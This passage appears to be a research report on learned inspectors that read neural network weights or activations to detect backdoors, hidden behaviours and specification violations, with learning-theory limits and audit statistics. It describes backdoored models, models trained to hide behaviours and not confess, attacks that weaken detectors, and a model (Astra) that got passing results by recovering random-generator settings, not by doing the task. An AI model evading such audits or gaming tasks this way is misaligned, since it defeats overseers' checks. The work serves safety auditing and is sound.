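In these experiments, much of the bias comes from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks that generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights than other networks that fit the same examples, so training is more likely to find them. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with random sampling of weights that fit the training images perfectly. Gradient descent generalised better when there were few training images, but its advantage generally shrank as the number rose from 30 to 600. Gradient descent therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, though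 the networks tested were small and each weight had only two possible values. The way developers constrain the weights may matter too. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong bias towards short programs.

These findings describe the population of networks an inspector might examine. They suggest that a trained network is more likely to follow a simple rule than to contain arbitrary exceptions, unless those exceptions were needed to fit its training data. In the toy case, if a developer wants an output of 1 only on low inputs, training is more likely to produce a network that keeps outputting 1 up to 210 than one that outputs 1 at a few scattered inputs above 200. An inspector could use this knowledge to look for the most likely violations, but it would help little in finding a flaw that someone planted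 deliberately.

Training favours simpler networks, but even a small language model is still extremely complicated. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that random weights would have a one in $10^{360\text{ million}}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. That is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits of information. They also found that networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions of weight space than those that generalised well.

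### The bias depends on the architecture

Researchers can build networks with very different biases. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined networks with random weights and found that those with ReLU units, the kind used in the toy networks, nearly always compute smooth, simple functions. Networks with tanh or sine units computed much more complicated functions, especially when they were deep and had large weights. The researchers also designed an architecture biased toward neither slowly nor rapidly varying functions, which gradient descent could train but which was practically useless.

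In a further experiment, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number, and say whether the remainder was small. With a smaller divisor, the label flips more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the version with the fewest flips. On the other versions, they could fit all the training examples but failed on new ones, while some networks with other units succeeded. The correct rule fits in one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. A rule with a short program is therefore not always simple for a ReLU network.

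Weight lists might be a difficult case for the same reason. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an automatic procedure to design new units for more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, where similar inputs usually have the same label, the procedure arrived at something close to the standard units. On tables, where a small change in one column can completely change the answer, the new units improved accuracy by allowing more complex functions. A list of weights is more like a table row than an image in this respect, because a single step in $c$ can reverse the verdict on a toy network.

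Even in transformers, an inductive bias that helps on one task can hurt on another. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) redesigned the non-linear parts of a transformer for one task at a time. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new versions learned two to three times faster than the standard design. Most lost their advantage on other tasks, and many did worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary text and computer code, the improvements were small but carried over better. The researchers argue that their results challenge the view of Goldblum and colleagues that one architecture suits a vast range of tasks.

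The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve one that already does. Goldblum and colleagues show that one general bias is enough to beat chance on many problems, but the later work shows that it is often not the best bias. A safety audit has to do more than beat chance, so the choice of architecture could matter a great deal.

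### When simplicity misleads

A learner that prefers simple rules may settle on a simple rule that is wrong. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape.

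The researchers could predict when this would happen by treating the network as a compressor, which pays for the length of its rule and for every label that the rule predicts badly. Let $K_s$ and $K_t$ be the lengths of the shortcut and of the true rule, and let $D_s$ and $D_t$ be the average number of extra bits per label that each one needs for corrections. The true rule becomes cheaper overall once the number of examples exceeds

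$$N^* = \frac{K_t - K_s}{D_s - D_t}.$$

Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The formula shows why rare violations are a problem for inspection. Suppose the true rule takes 10,000 bits and never errs, while a shortcut takes 1,000 bits and is wrong about one network in 1,000. The shortcut needs about 0.0114 extra bits per label, so a learner of this kind would switch to the true rule after about 790,000 examples. If the shortcut fails on only one network in a million, the learner would switch after about 420 million examples. If the two rules agree on every network in the training population, then $D_s = D_t$ and the learner never switches. This happens when developers want an inspector to detect deception but it learns to detect the Alice trigger instead.

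More data can also do harm. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added watermarks to the images that revealed which of several sources each image came from. Knowing the source helped to predict the label. The networks needed many examples to learn all the watermarks, so they relied on the digit's shape at intermediate sample sizes. With still more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would not help with images from a new source.

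A bias toward simplicity can also cause errors when observations are inaccurate. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on strings of bits with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on strings without flipped bits. The transformers succeeded when the label was, for example, the majority among a few of the bits. They typically failed when it was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, even though they did nearly as well as possible on other strings with flipped bits. The best rule for noisy strings is often simpler than the true rule, and the transformers learned the simpler one. An inspector trained on slightly inaccurate weights might similarly learn to ignore a difference of one step in $c$. A weaker simplicity bias did not prevent the failure, since LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker bias, also failed.

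### A bias that is exactly right for weights

One bias suits weights whatever the population. It treats networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units as equivalent, since reordering doesn't change the function, as the toy case showed. Suppose a network computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\phi$ applies the same operation, such as $\max(0, \cdot)$, to each hidden unit separately. For any reordering $P$,

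$$(W_2P^{-1})\,\phi(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1).$$

A layer of 64 units has $64!$ possible orderings, or about $10^{89}$, and two such layers have about $10^{178}$ combined. An ordinary inspector has to learn from examples that all the resulting lists of weights should get the same verdict, and it may never learn this fully.

Developers can build the symmetry in instead. For the toy network, let the inspector have the form

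$$g = \rho\Big(c,\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} \psi(w_i, b_i, v_i)\Big),$$

where training determines the functions $\psi$ and $\rho$. The order of the hidden units cannot affect the verdict because it does not affect the sum. This restriction doesn't exclude the correct inspector. Let $\psi$ list the 55 values of $v_i\max(0, w_ix + b_i)$ for the inputs from 201 to 255, and let $\rho$ add $c$ to each total and answer "does not match" if any result is positive. The inspector is then right about all $2^{80}$ networks.

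Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer's units rearranges the weights on both sides of it. In *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), Kolter, Finn and colleagues solved this with *equivariant* layers, meaning that reordering the inspected network's units reorders each layer's outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Adding up the final outputs gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the order. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) does the same with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) presents a procedure that automatically constructs such inspectors for other architectures, given a description of their symmetries.

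ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias $b$ by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the function unchanged. An inspector can take this into account as well.

These biases are safe for every behavioural specification, since the networks they treat as equivalent have identical outputs. Ignoring the order of hidden units is also safe for many mechanistic specifications, such as "no hidden unit is active above 200". It would be wrong only for a specification that refers to a unit by its position, such as "the third unit is never active".

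However, the symmetry removes only a small part of the difficulty. A network with ten inputs, 64 hidden units and one output has 769 weights. At 8 bits each, there are about $10^{1{,}852}$ such networks. Treating reorderings of the hidden units as equivalent divides this by at most about $10^{89}$, leaving about $10^{1{,}763}$. The no-free-lunch theorem also still applies. In the toy case, more than $2^{2^{77}}$ labelings respect the symmetry, and we can choose the bad labeling in the proof of Theorem 7.1 from among them.

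### Is "matches" a simple function of the weights?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that a learner avoids the no-free-lunch theorem only by making an assumption, and that evidence about photographs, tables and text does not support the assumption an inspector needs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make a general version of this objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theory proves that learning works better with a simple *class* of classifiers, meaning one with a small VC dimension. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an *individual* classifier to its success on new cases, and that appeals to "simplicity" rely on an unstated assumption nobody has defended.

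The proof of the bound for short inspectors never uses the fact that short programs are simple, so the bound is not such a theorem. The proof would work equally well if we gave the largest shares to the most convoluted classifiers, as long as we did so before seeing the examples. Short descriptions help because there are few of them. At most $2^{10{,}000}$ classifiers can have a share as large as that of the 10,000-bit inspector, so they form a small class in the classical sense. One could also choose a programming language in which some bizarre rule has a very short program. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor favours simplicity according to some way of measuring it. Calling a network's bias a simplicity bias therefore gives no reason to expect it to suit a particular problem.

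We therefore have to test the assumption on inspection itself, and it holds in the toy case. As $x$ increases, the sum inside a toy network follows at most four straight pieces, so its highest value for $x$ above 200 must occur at an end of one of them. Checking eight inputs is always enough, and a very short program can find them. The labels of all $2^{80}$ networks therefore have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity.

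The rule can also be simple even when a small change in the weights reverses the verdict. With $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = 1$ and the other weights apart from $c$ at zero, the network satisfies the specification when $c$ is −128 or −127 and violates it at the other 254 values. The rule here is a cutoff on $c$, which is one of the easiest kinds of rule to learn. Small violations are a serious problem only if many networks lie close to the cutoff, as they do in the population built from coin tosses. Something similar could happen in practice if developers kept adjusting a network until it barely passed their tests.

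A short rule may take far too long to run on larger networks. One example is "try every prompt and report any payment above the limit". Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a neural inspector performs a limited number of steps for each network. Goldblum and colleagues note that this limit prevents transformers from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well. A rule that is both short and fast probably doesn't exist for the networks that encode 3-SAT problems, but it might exist for the networks that developers train.

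Nobody can run the toy test for "deceptive" or "safe" because nobody has a program that computes the right verdicts. The labels people can supply may follow a short rule, but that rule could be the wrong one.

Rare violations weaken the guarantee further, even when the specification is precise. If one network in 1,000 violates it, a checker that misses every violation adds only 0.001 to its overall error, and a gap of 0.059 is far too wide to rule that out. To limit the false-pass rate, we have to apply the bound to the violating networks alone. A million examples contain only about 1,000 of these, which gives a gap of 1.9 and so no guarantee. Reducing the gap to 0.06 would take a million violating networks, or about a billion networks in all. Developers could plant that many violations, but the guarantee would then cover only planted ones.

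A simplicity bias will therefore help if several conditions hold for the networks that auditors meet. Some rule must separate violating from satisfying networks, and its description must be short compared with the number of violating examples. The rule must also run fast enough, and the inspector's architecture must favour it, unlike the remainders that ReLU networks failed to learn. There must be enough examples on which tempting shortcuts give the wrong answer. Auditors can partly check the first condition by training an inspector, compressing it and calculating the bound for violating networks. If a short inspector catches nearly all of a million violations and raises few false alarms, a simple rule exists for that population.

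## How well have learned inspectors done so far?

Learned inspectors have done well on networks that resemble their training examples, and usually much worse on others. None seems accurate enough yet for a safety audit to rely on it alone. One of the better detectors of planted flaws caught 94% of them but also raised false alarms on 20% of sound networks, and all these networks were tiny. General-purpose language models have recently done much better on small networks, if they can write code and are given an exact specification.

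### Reading a network's history from its weights

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) ran an early large experiment on how much a network's weights reveal about its training. In *Classifying the classifier*, they trained 16,000 small image classifiers and saved each one at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. They picked the training settings at random, including the dataset, the initial weights and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). They then used labelled examples to train inspectors to recover these settings. The labels were certain because the researchers had chosen the settings themselves.

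The best inspectors were deep networks, which recovered every setting tested fairly accurately except the batch size, the number of images used in each update. A much simpler inspector, a linear classifier given only summary statistics for each layer, did nearly as well at identifying the dataset and the optimiser. Deep inspectors also did well when given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network.

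The test networks came from the same random mixture of settings as the training networks, so the experiment doesn't show how the inspectors would handle an unfamiliar optimiser or architecture. It also showed that the initial weights leave one of the strongest traces in a trained network. This makes other properties harder to detect, because two networks can have very different weights just from starting with different random numbers.

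### One family at a time

Horwitz and colleagues recommend a separate inspector for each family of networks with a common ancestor, because the starting point matters so much. Their linear inspector, described earlier, worked well within one family, even though the ancestor had been through its training data just once. The inspector scored only 0.502 when every network had its own random start.

More examples helped if they came from the same family, but examples from other families hurt. With 350 training networks from one family, the inspector scored 0.844 on that family. Adding 350 networks from a second family lowered the score to 0.752, and adding a third family lowered it to 0.686. Adding a fourth raised it only to 0.724.

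The inspector ProbeX learns a set of input vectors, passes them through a single layer of the inspected network, and classifies the results. The test used image classifiers from four families. Each classifier had learned 50 of 100 image classes, and the task was to identify which ones. ProbeX scored 0.799 on average, compared with 0.664 for a linear inspector and 0.5 for guessing. Its score ranged from 0.705 to 0.885 depending on the family.

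ProbeX also handled specifications it had not been trained on, as long as someone stated them in words. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on pictures of a single category, and trained ProbeX to match a copy's weights to its category's name. For copies fine-tuned on new categories, ProbeX picked the right name out of 30 in 89.8% of cases. In a harder version with 150 new categories and fewer training networks per category, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

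All these copies descended from Stable Diffusion, and ProbeX only works on families it was trained on. This may be manageable for public models. Of about 250,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, half belonged to 20 families, and over 70% belonged to the 196 families with at least 100 members. Training an inspector for another family takes less than ten minutes once there are labelled examples. But a company that trains a model from scratch starts a new family with no labelled examples. Developers could create some by planting flaws in copies of the model, though planted flaws may differ from natural ones.

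### Finding planted flaws

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is a planted flaw that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme to find ways to detect backdoors. Simple inspectors can do well at this task. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites 2024 work by Huster and colleagues in which linear classifiers detected trojans in several kinds of network from weight statistics alone. These classifiers had to train on networks that contained trojans, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could defeat them.

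Kabra and colleagues wanted an inspector that could find backdoors without having seen any. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer English questions about a tiny transformer, given the transformer's weights.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 99%, but this measures how well the language model could predict a tiny transformer's outputs, not how well it could find flaws. The language model did only the multiplications by the weight matrices, in five separate passes, and ordinary code did the rest. When it had to work through a larger block in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, almost exactly what a classifier could reach without using the block's weights.

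For the audit, the language model trained on about 4,400 transformers, learning to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" Many of the transformers had harmless oddities, such as units that never activate, but none had a backdoor. Kabra and colleagues then tested the language model on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers. For each one, they asked 13 questions and added up how suspicious the answers were. They decided which answers counted as suspicious, so part of the specification came from them and not from examples.

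They measured success by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect inspector gives 1. For backdoors with the trigger at the start of the input, the AUROC was 0.93, and the inspector could catch 94% of the backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. The AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of attack. The table compares the inspector with the strongest hand-made statistic on each kind in the mixture.

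| Attack | Learned inspector | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| The same, trained to look normal to such statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| A much weaker backdoor at the start | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The hand-made statistic measures the part of the network that the first attack strengthens, so it works best on that attack and does no better than chance on the last two. The learned inspector is somewhat less accurate than the statistic on the first attack but more accurate on the others, which is an advantage for an auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect.

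The backdoors were partly familiar, though, because in one of the harmless oddities a particular word fragment pushed the network towards a particular answer, much as a backdoor does. All the transformers also had the same architecture and only about 2,000 weights each. In practice, false alarms would far outnumber true ones. If one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 20% mean that only about one alarm in 214 is genuine.

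### Can a general-purpose model read weights unaided?

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had learned by reading their weights, without extra training. According to the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play without being given a list of candidates. It also identified whether small language models had learned Python, English or Japanese written in Latin letters, even though the researchers had removed the models' first and last layers.

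An inspector may answer correctly by recognising a familiar kind of network rather than by following its computation. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model received every weight as text and had no tools. Both times, it correctly named CIFAR-10, a very well-known dataset, with at least 90% confidence.

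Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one of these classifiers, which left its computation otherwise unchanged. Claude still noticed that the outputs for the four vehicle classes belonged together. But it gave them the names that usually go with those positions, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. All nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

Claude also named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It described a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these results come from single runs, but they show a consistent pattern. Claude calculated local properties of the weights accurately, then interpreted them using familiar datasets. This inductive bias suits networks trained on famous datasets but misleads on others.

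*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with games. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. However, the prompt explained what each input stood for, and the first layer of such a network is close to a picture of the playing board. A person can also see the paddle or the maze in a simple heat map of the weights. On three games for which the team trained its own networks, Astra reliably recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. In a whack-a-mole game, for example, it mistook the whacking action for one the player avoids.

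The same team also tried a safety audit, in which they gave Astra two language models with 190 million weights each, one of which produced gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Astra could read the weights but could not run any code.

- It picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout training.
- It was right in 7 of 10 runs when the poison came at the end of training, and guessing does at least that well 17% of the time.
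- It was right in 23 of 32 trials with pairs of *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter in each pair made the model lie or run scams. Guessing does this well about 1% of the time, but all the pairs came from the same four adapters.
- It was right in 13 of 32 and then 17 of 32 trials when one adapter contained a backdoor, which is no better than chance.

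Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. Its ten successes on the first task are also weak evidence about other models, because they all involved the same poisoned model and relied on the same clue. The clue was that training had clearly changed the weights of some rare word fragments. Goworek and colleagues think those weights changed because the gibberish contained the fragments, so a backdoor with a different effect might leave no such clue. Because one model in every pair was bad, the experiments do not measure a false-alarm rate or show how Astra would judge a single model.

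### When someone states the specification

Learned inspectors do much better when they have an exact question and can calculate. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra a written task, the weights of one or more small networks, and Python. Astra could run a network at most 50 times and could not train anything. The tasks included building and repairing networks as well as checking them. Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 tasks (83%).

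Astra passed all 448 tasks in which the weights alone determine the answer. In one task, it had to work out how many steps a network containing six counters would take before its outputs repeated. The answer could exceed $10^{13}$, while one run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and combined the cycles using a standard theorem about remainders. It solved all 20 versions without running the network. Its accuracy also held for unusual units based on sine and triangle waves, which suggests that it was not just recognising familiar designs.

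In tasks that asked whether a stated claim about a network was true, Astra passed 15 of 15 when the answer could be determined from the weights, and 32 of 57 when it depended on how the network would treat photographs that Astra could not see. All 25 failures came from one kind of task, in which Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. Astra passed 2 of the 27 tasks in which the repairs came within six percentage points of the required accuracy, and all 30 of the rest.

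Most of Astra's failures evidently came from its own methods rather than the missing photographs, since the information it needed was available. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave other models 30 of the tasks on which Astra did worst, under the same rules. Astra had passed 13 of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. On the 15 tasks that depended on photographs, the number of passes rose from 1 to 14. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the newer model's advantage, because the researchers picked tasks that Astra had done badly on.

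Astra achieved some early successes by finding the hidden answers rather than by understanding the networks. Training had left a few initial weights unchanged, and Astra used them to work out the settings of the random number generator that had produced them. Those settings revealed the answers. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the affected tasks. After the rebuild, Astra went from passing four out of five attempts on one task to passing none.

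### Reading activations

An inspector that reads activations depends on someone choosing inputs that trigger the flaw. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, trained one company's language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of another company's model. The training questions concerned positive and negative reviews, emotions and languages. The test question, which was not part of the training, was whether the second model was lying.

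The inspector's accuracy depended heavily on its training questions. It was about 75% when the inspector had trained only on reviews, but about 50%, no better than guessing, when it had also trained on emotions and languages. Each figure is an average of only two runs. To choose the right mixture of training questions, an auditor would need to test the inspector on some confirmed lies, which are scarce.

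In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained inspectors on about a million examples and let them answer in free text. Each oracle learned from the activations of one base model. The team then tested it on fine-tuned versions of that model that kept secrets, so it faced new flaws within a family it had trained on. Unlike in the earlier study, adding more kinds of training question nearly always helped.

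One group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Another model secretly obeyed coded instructions, and the oracle identified the instructions in 59% of trials, compared with 52%. The oracle also matched or beat the best *black-box* method, one that uses only inputs and outputs, on two of three such tests. That method simply had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

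These tests assume there is a secret and check whether the inspector can identify it, so they don't measure false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when its confidence is low. Natural-language autoencoders, which Ahmed mentions as a related method, learn to describe activations without labelled examples, so nobody has to choose the right training questions.

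*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison with black-box methods. The researchers made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

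The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could use only ordinary chat. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from example conversations, success was about 34% with or without these tools. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

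Activation oracles were among the better tools of this type and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But finding the right clue did not always help, because the agent sometimes ignored it or could not tell it from noise. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these results also lack a false-alarm rate.

### Is this what the theory predicts?

The table shows what each test contained that the inspector's training did not.

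| Inspector | Where the specification came from | New in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Labelled examples | Only the individual networks | Fairly high accuracy for most settings |
| ProbeX | A category name, with examples of how to apply such names | Categories, within one family | 89.8% with 30 categories, about 50% with 150 |
| Kabra and colleagues | Examples, and the researchers' choice of suspicious answers | Backdoors, on the same architecture | AUROC 0.81 |
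| Costarelli and colleagues | A question in words, with examples of other questions | Lying | Between about 50% and just over 75%, depending on training |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A question in words, with examples of other questions | Secrets, within one family | 21% and 59% on two of the tests |
| Astra with code | An exact written task | Networks, some with unusual units | 448 of 448 when the weights fix the answer |

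Learning theory leads us to expect this success on familiar networks and failure on unfamiliar ones, since its guarantees cover only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. The perfect score in the last row is also consistent with the theory, because Astra had the exact specification and could compute the answers.

But the pattern doesn't prove that the theorems explain the failures. The linear inspector that scored 0.502 was trained and tested on the same population of networks with random starts, so a change of population can't explain its failure. It may have had too few examples, at most 500, or there may be no good linear rule. With random starts, a hidden unit that does a particular job can be anywhere in its layer, but a linear rule can only detect it in a fixed place. Eilertsen and colleagues also used networks with random starts, but their inspectors had deeper architectures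 and thousands of examples, and they succeeded.

Even if all of these inspectors had succeeded, this would not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because developers may never produce the populations on which a learner must fail.

### Are imperfect inspectors worth using?

Some researchers hoped that reading a network's internals would do more than add another imperfect test. They argued that a deceptive system can produce whatever outputs its testers want to see, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the study of deception detectors discussed earlier, once accepted this argument but rejected it in 2025.

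Nanda objects that the case for interpretability rests on the weaknesses of behavioural tests but leaves out equally basic weaknesses in interpretability. The tools for reading internals only approximate what a network computes, partly because networks can store many concepts in the same units. It is also very hard to prove that a network has no deceptive mechanism, because a search that finds none may have missed one. Nanda would be shocked if simple classifiers of activations gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, though that might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied setting.

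One reply is that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Nanda accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone can understand that much. One sceptic estimated that existing explanations cover 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address. A stronger reply is that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results in every test that anybody runs, only evidence from inside the models could distinguish them. Such evidence would therefore be valuable, but the argument doesn't establish that today's inspectors can supply it.

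The results so far mostly support Nanda. In *AuditBench*, black-box tools beat those that read a model's internals, and the learned backdoor detector lost accuracy when attackers made the backdoors fainter. Nanda also acknowledged that large numbers of AI systems doing research might change this in ways that are hard to foresee. The increase from 13 to 29 tasks between two versions of Astra is some reason to take that possibility seriously, at least for small networks and exact questions.

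Nanda still favours using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. The others include having a second model read a system's written reasoning, and testing the system in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. A weak inspector can add a lot if it catches flaws that the other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of violating networks and an inspector misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 8% of violating networks go undetected. If the inspector misses every network that the tests miss, 20% still go undetected and the inspector adds only false alarms.

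Different methods seem to catch different flaws. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it automatically generated test conversations, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the deference in 41. Its overall success rate fell slightly, so it may be better to run such methods separately and combine their findings than to give them all to one investigator.

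An inspector's alarms are also more useful if someone can check them. If the inspector names a suspected trigger, an auditor can run the network on it, so a wrong guess does little harm. An auditor could not check Astra's verdicts on poisoned models this way, because Astra never identified a trigger. A verdict of "matches" is even harder to check, because it gives the auditor nothing to test.

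## Can an inspector's test score be trusted on new networks?

An inspector's test score can be trusted on new networks if they come from the same population as the test networks. This guarantee holds for every population and every inspector, however complicated, and often takes only a few hundred test networks. It fails if the population changes, as it may when an inspector trained on today's models is used on the next generation, or if someone builds a network to fool the inspector.

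### How many networks does a test need?

Suppose that an auditor draws $m$ fresh networks independently from the population, establishes the correct verdict on each, and counts the mistakes of a finished inspector. Let $L$ be the inspector's true error probability and $\hat{L}_m$ the share of test networks it gets wrong. Devroye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, to show that

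$$\mathbf{P}\{|\hat{L}_m - L| > \epsilon\} \leq 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side falls to 5% at $m = 738$. With about 740 networks, the measured error is therefore within five percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many networks, so a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

The formula doesn't depend on the population or on how the inspector works. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits how good a learned inspector is guaranteed to be, because a test only measures how good the inspector is. For example, on the population built from 4.3 billion coin tosses, a test of 740 networks would very probably give the 1-nearest-neighbour inspector an error between 43% and 53%, correctly showing that it is almost useless there.

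The test networks must be new to the inspector, because an inspector that memorises its training examples makes no mistakes on them, whatever its true error. Choosing among several inspectors by their test scores weakens the guarantee only slightly. With $N$ inspectors, the bound becomes $2Ne^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, so testing 1,000 inspectors takes about 2,120 networks, compared with 740 for one.

The guarantee can disappear when the choice of inspectors is unlimited. Devroye and colleagues leave proving this as an exercise. For example, there could be an inspector for every possible short list of networks, each right about the networks on its list and wrong about all others. Anyone who has seen the test networks can then pick the inspector whose list matches them exactly. That inspector gets a perfect score but is wrong about nearly every network in a large population.

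### What if violations are rare?

If one network in 1,000 violates the specification, a test of 740 networks has a 48% chance of containing no violating networks. In that case, an inspector that passes everything would get a perfect score. The auditor therefore has to test the inspector separately on violating and satisfying networks.

Suppose the inspector rejects all 3,000 violating networks in a random sample. If its false-pass rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.001. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is at most about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2%, because it allows for the largest possible variance, and results vary much less when mistakes are rare.

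Finding 3,000 violations in this population would take about three million labelled networks. Developers could plant violations instead, but the result would again apply only to planted violations.

Even a very accurate inspector raises mostly false alarms when violations are this rare. Suppose an inspector has a false-pass rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1,000 of a million networks violate the specification, it catches 999 of them but also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 is genuine. A verdict of "matches" is much more informative, since it lowers the chance of a violation from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

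These figures depend on how common violations are as well as on the inspector. If one network in ten violated the specification and the inspector's two error rates stayed the same, a network that passed would have about a one-in-8,900 chance of violating it.

### Does a poor score mean that the task is impossible?

A poor score shows that an inspector is bad, but not that a better one is impossible. To show that no better one is possible, the auditor would need to know the Bayes error, which no method can estimate reliably for every distribution. Devroye and colleagues prove in Theorem 8.5 that for any sample size, any estimation method and any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least $1/4 - \epsilon$ on average.

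The proof compares two kinds of label. In both cases, each observation is one of $K$ equally likely possibilities.

- With *noisy labels*, every label is a fresh coin toss, even when the same observation turns up again. The Bayes error is one half.
- With *fixed labels*, one coin toss settles the label of each observation for good. The Bayes error is zero.

Only a repeated observation can reveal which kind of label the data have. With a million examples and $K = 10^{15}$, the chance of any repeat is about 0.05%. Without a repeat, both kinds of data look like the same series of coin tosses, so the method has to give the same estimate for both. The distances from that estimate to 0 and to 1/2 add up to at least 1/2, so their average is at least 1/4.

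This is mainly a problem for inspectors that see only part of a network. If the inspector has the full weights and the specification is precise, we already know the Bayes error is zero, but we can't tell from a poor score whether any learner could find a good rule or run it fast enough. An inspector that reads activations may do badly because the activations lack the necessary information or because it fails to use that information. The inspector that Costarelli and colleagues tested on detecting lies did no better than guessing after one course of training but clearly better after another. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the activations contained no sign of lying.

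A good score is more informative. If an accurate test measures an error of 3%, the Bayes error is at most about 3%.

### When the population changes

*Domain adaptation* is the study of classifiers that learn from one distribution and must work on another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across distributions, so the usual guarantee fails.

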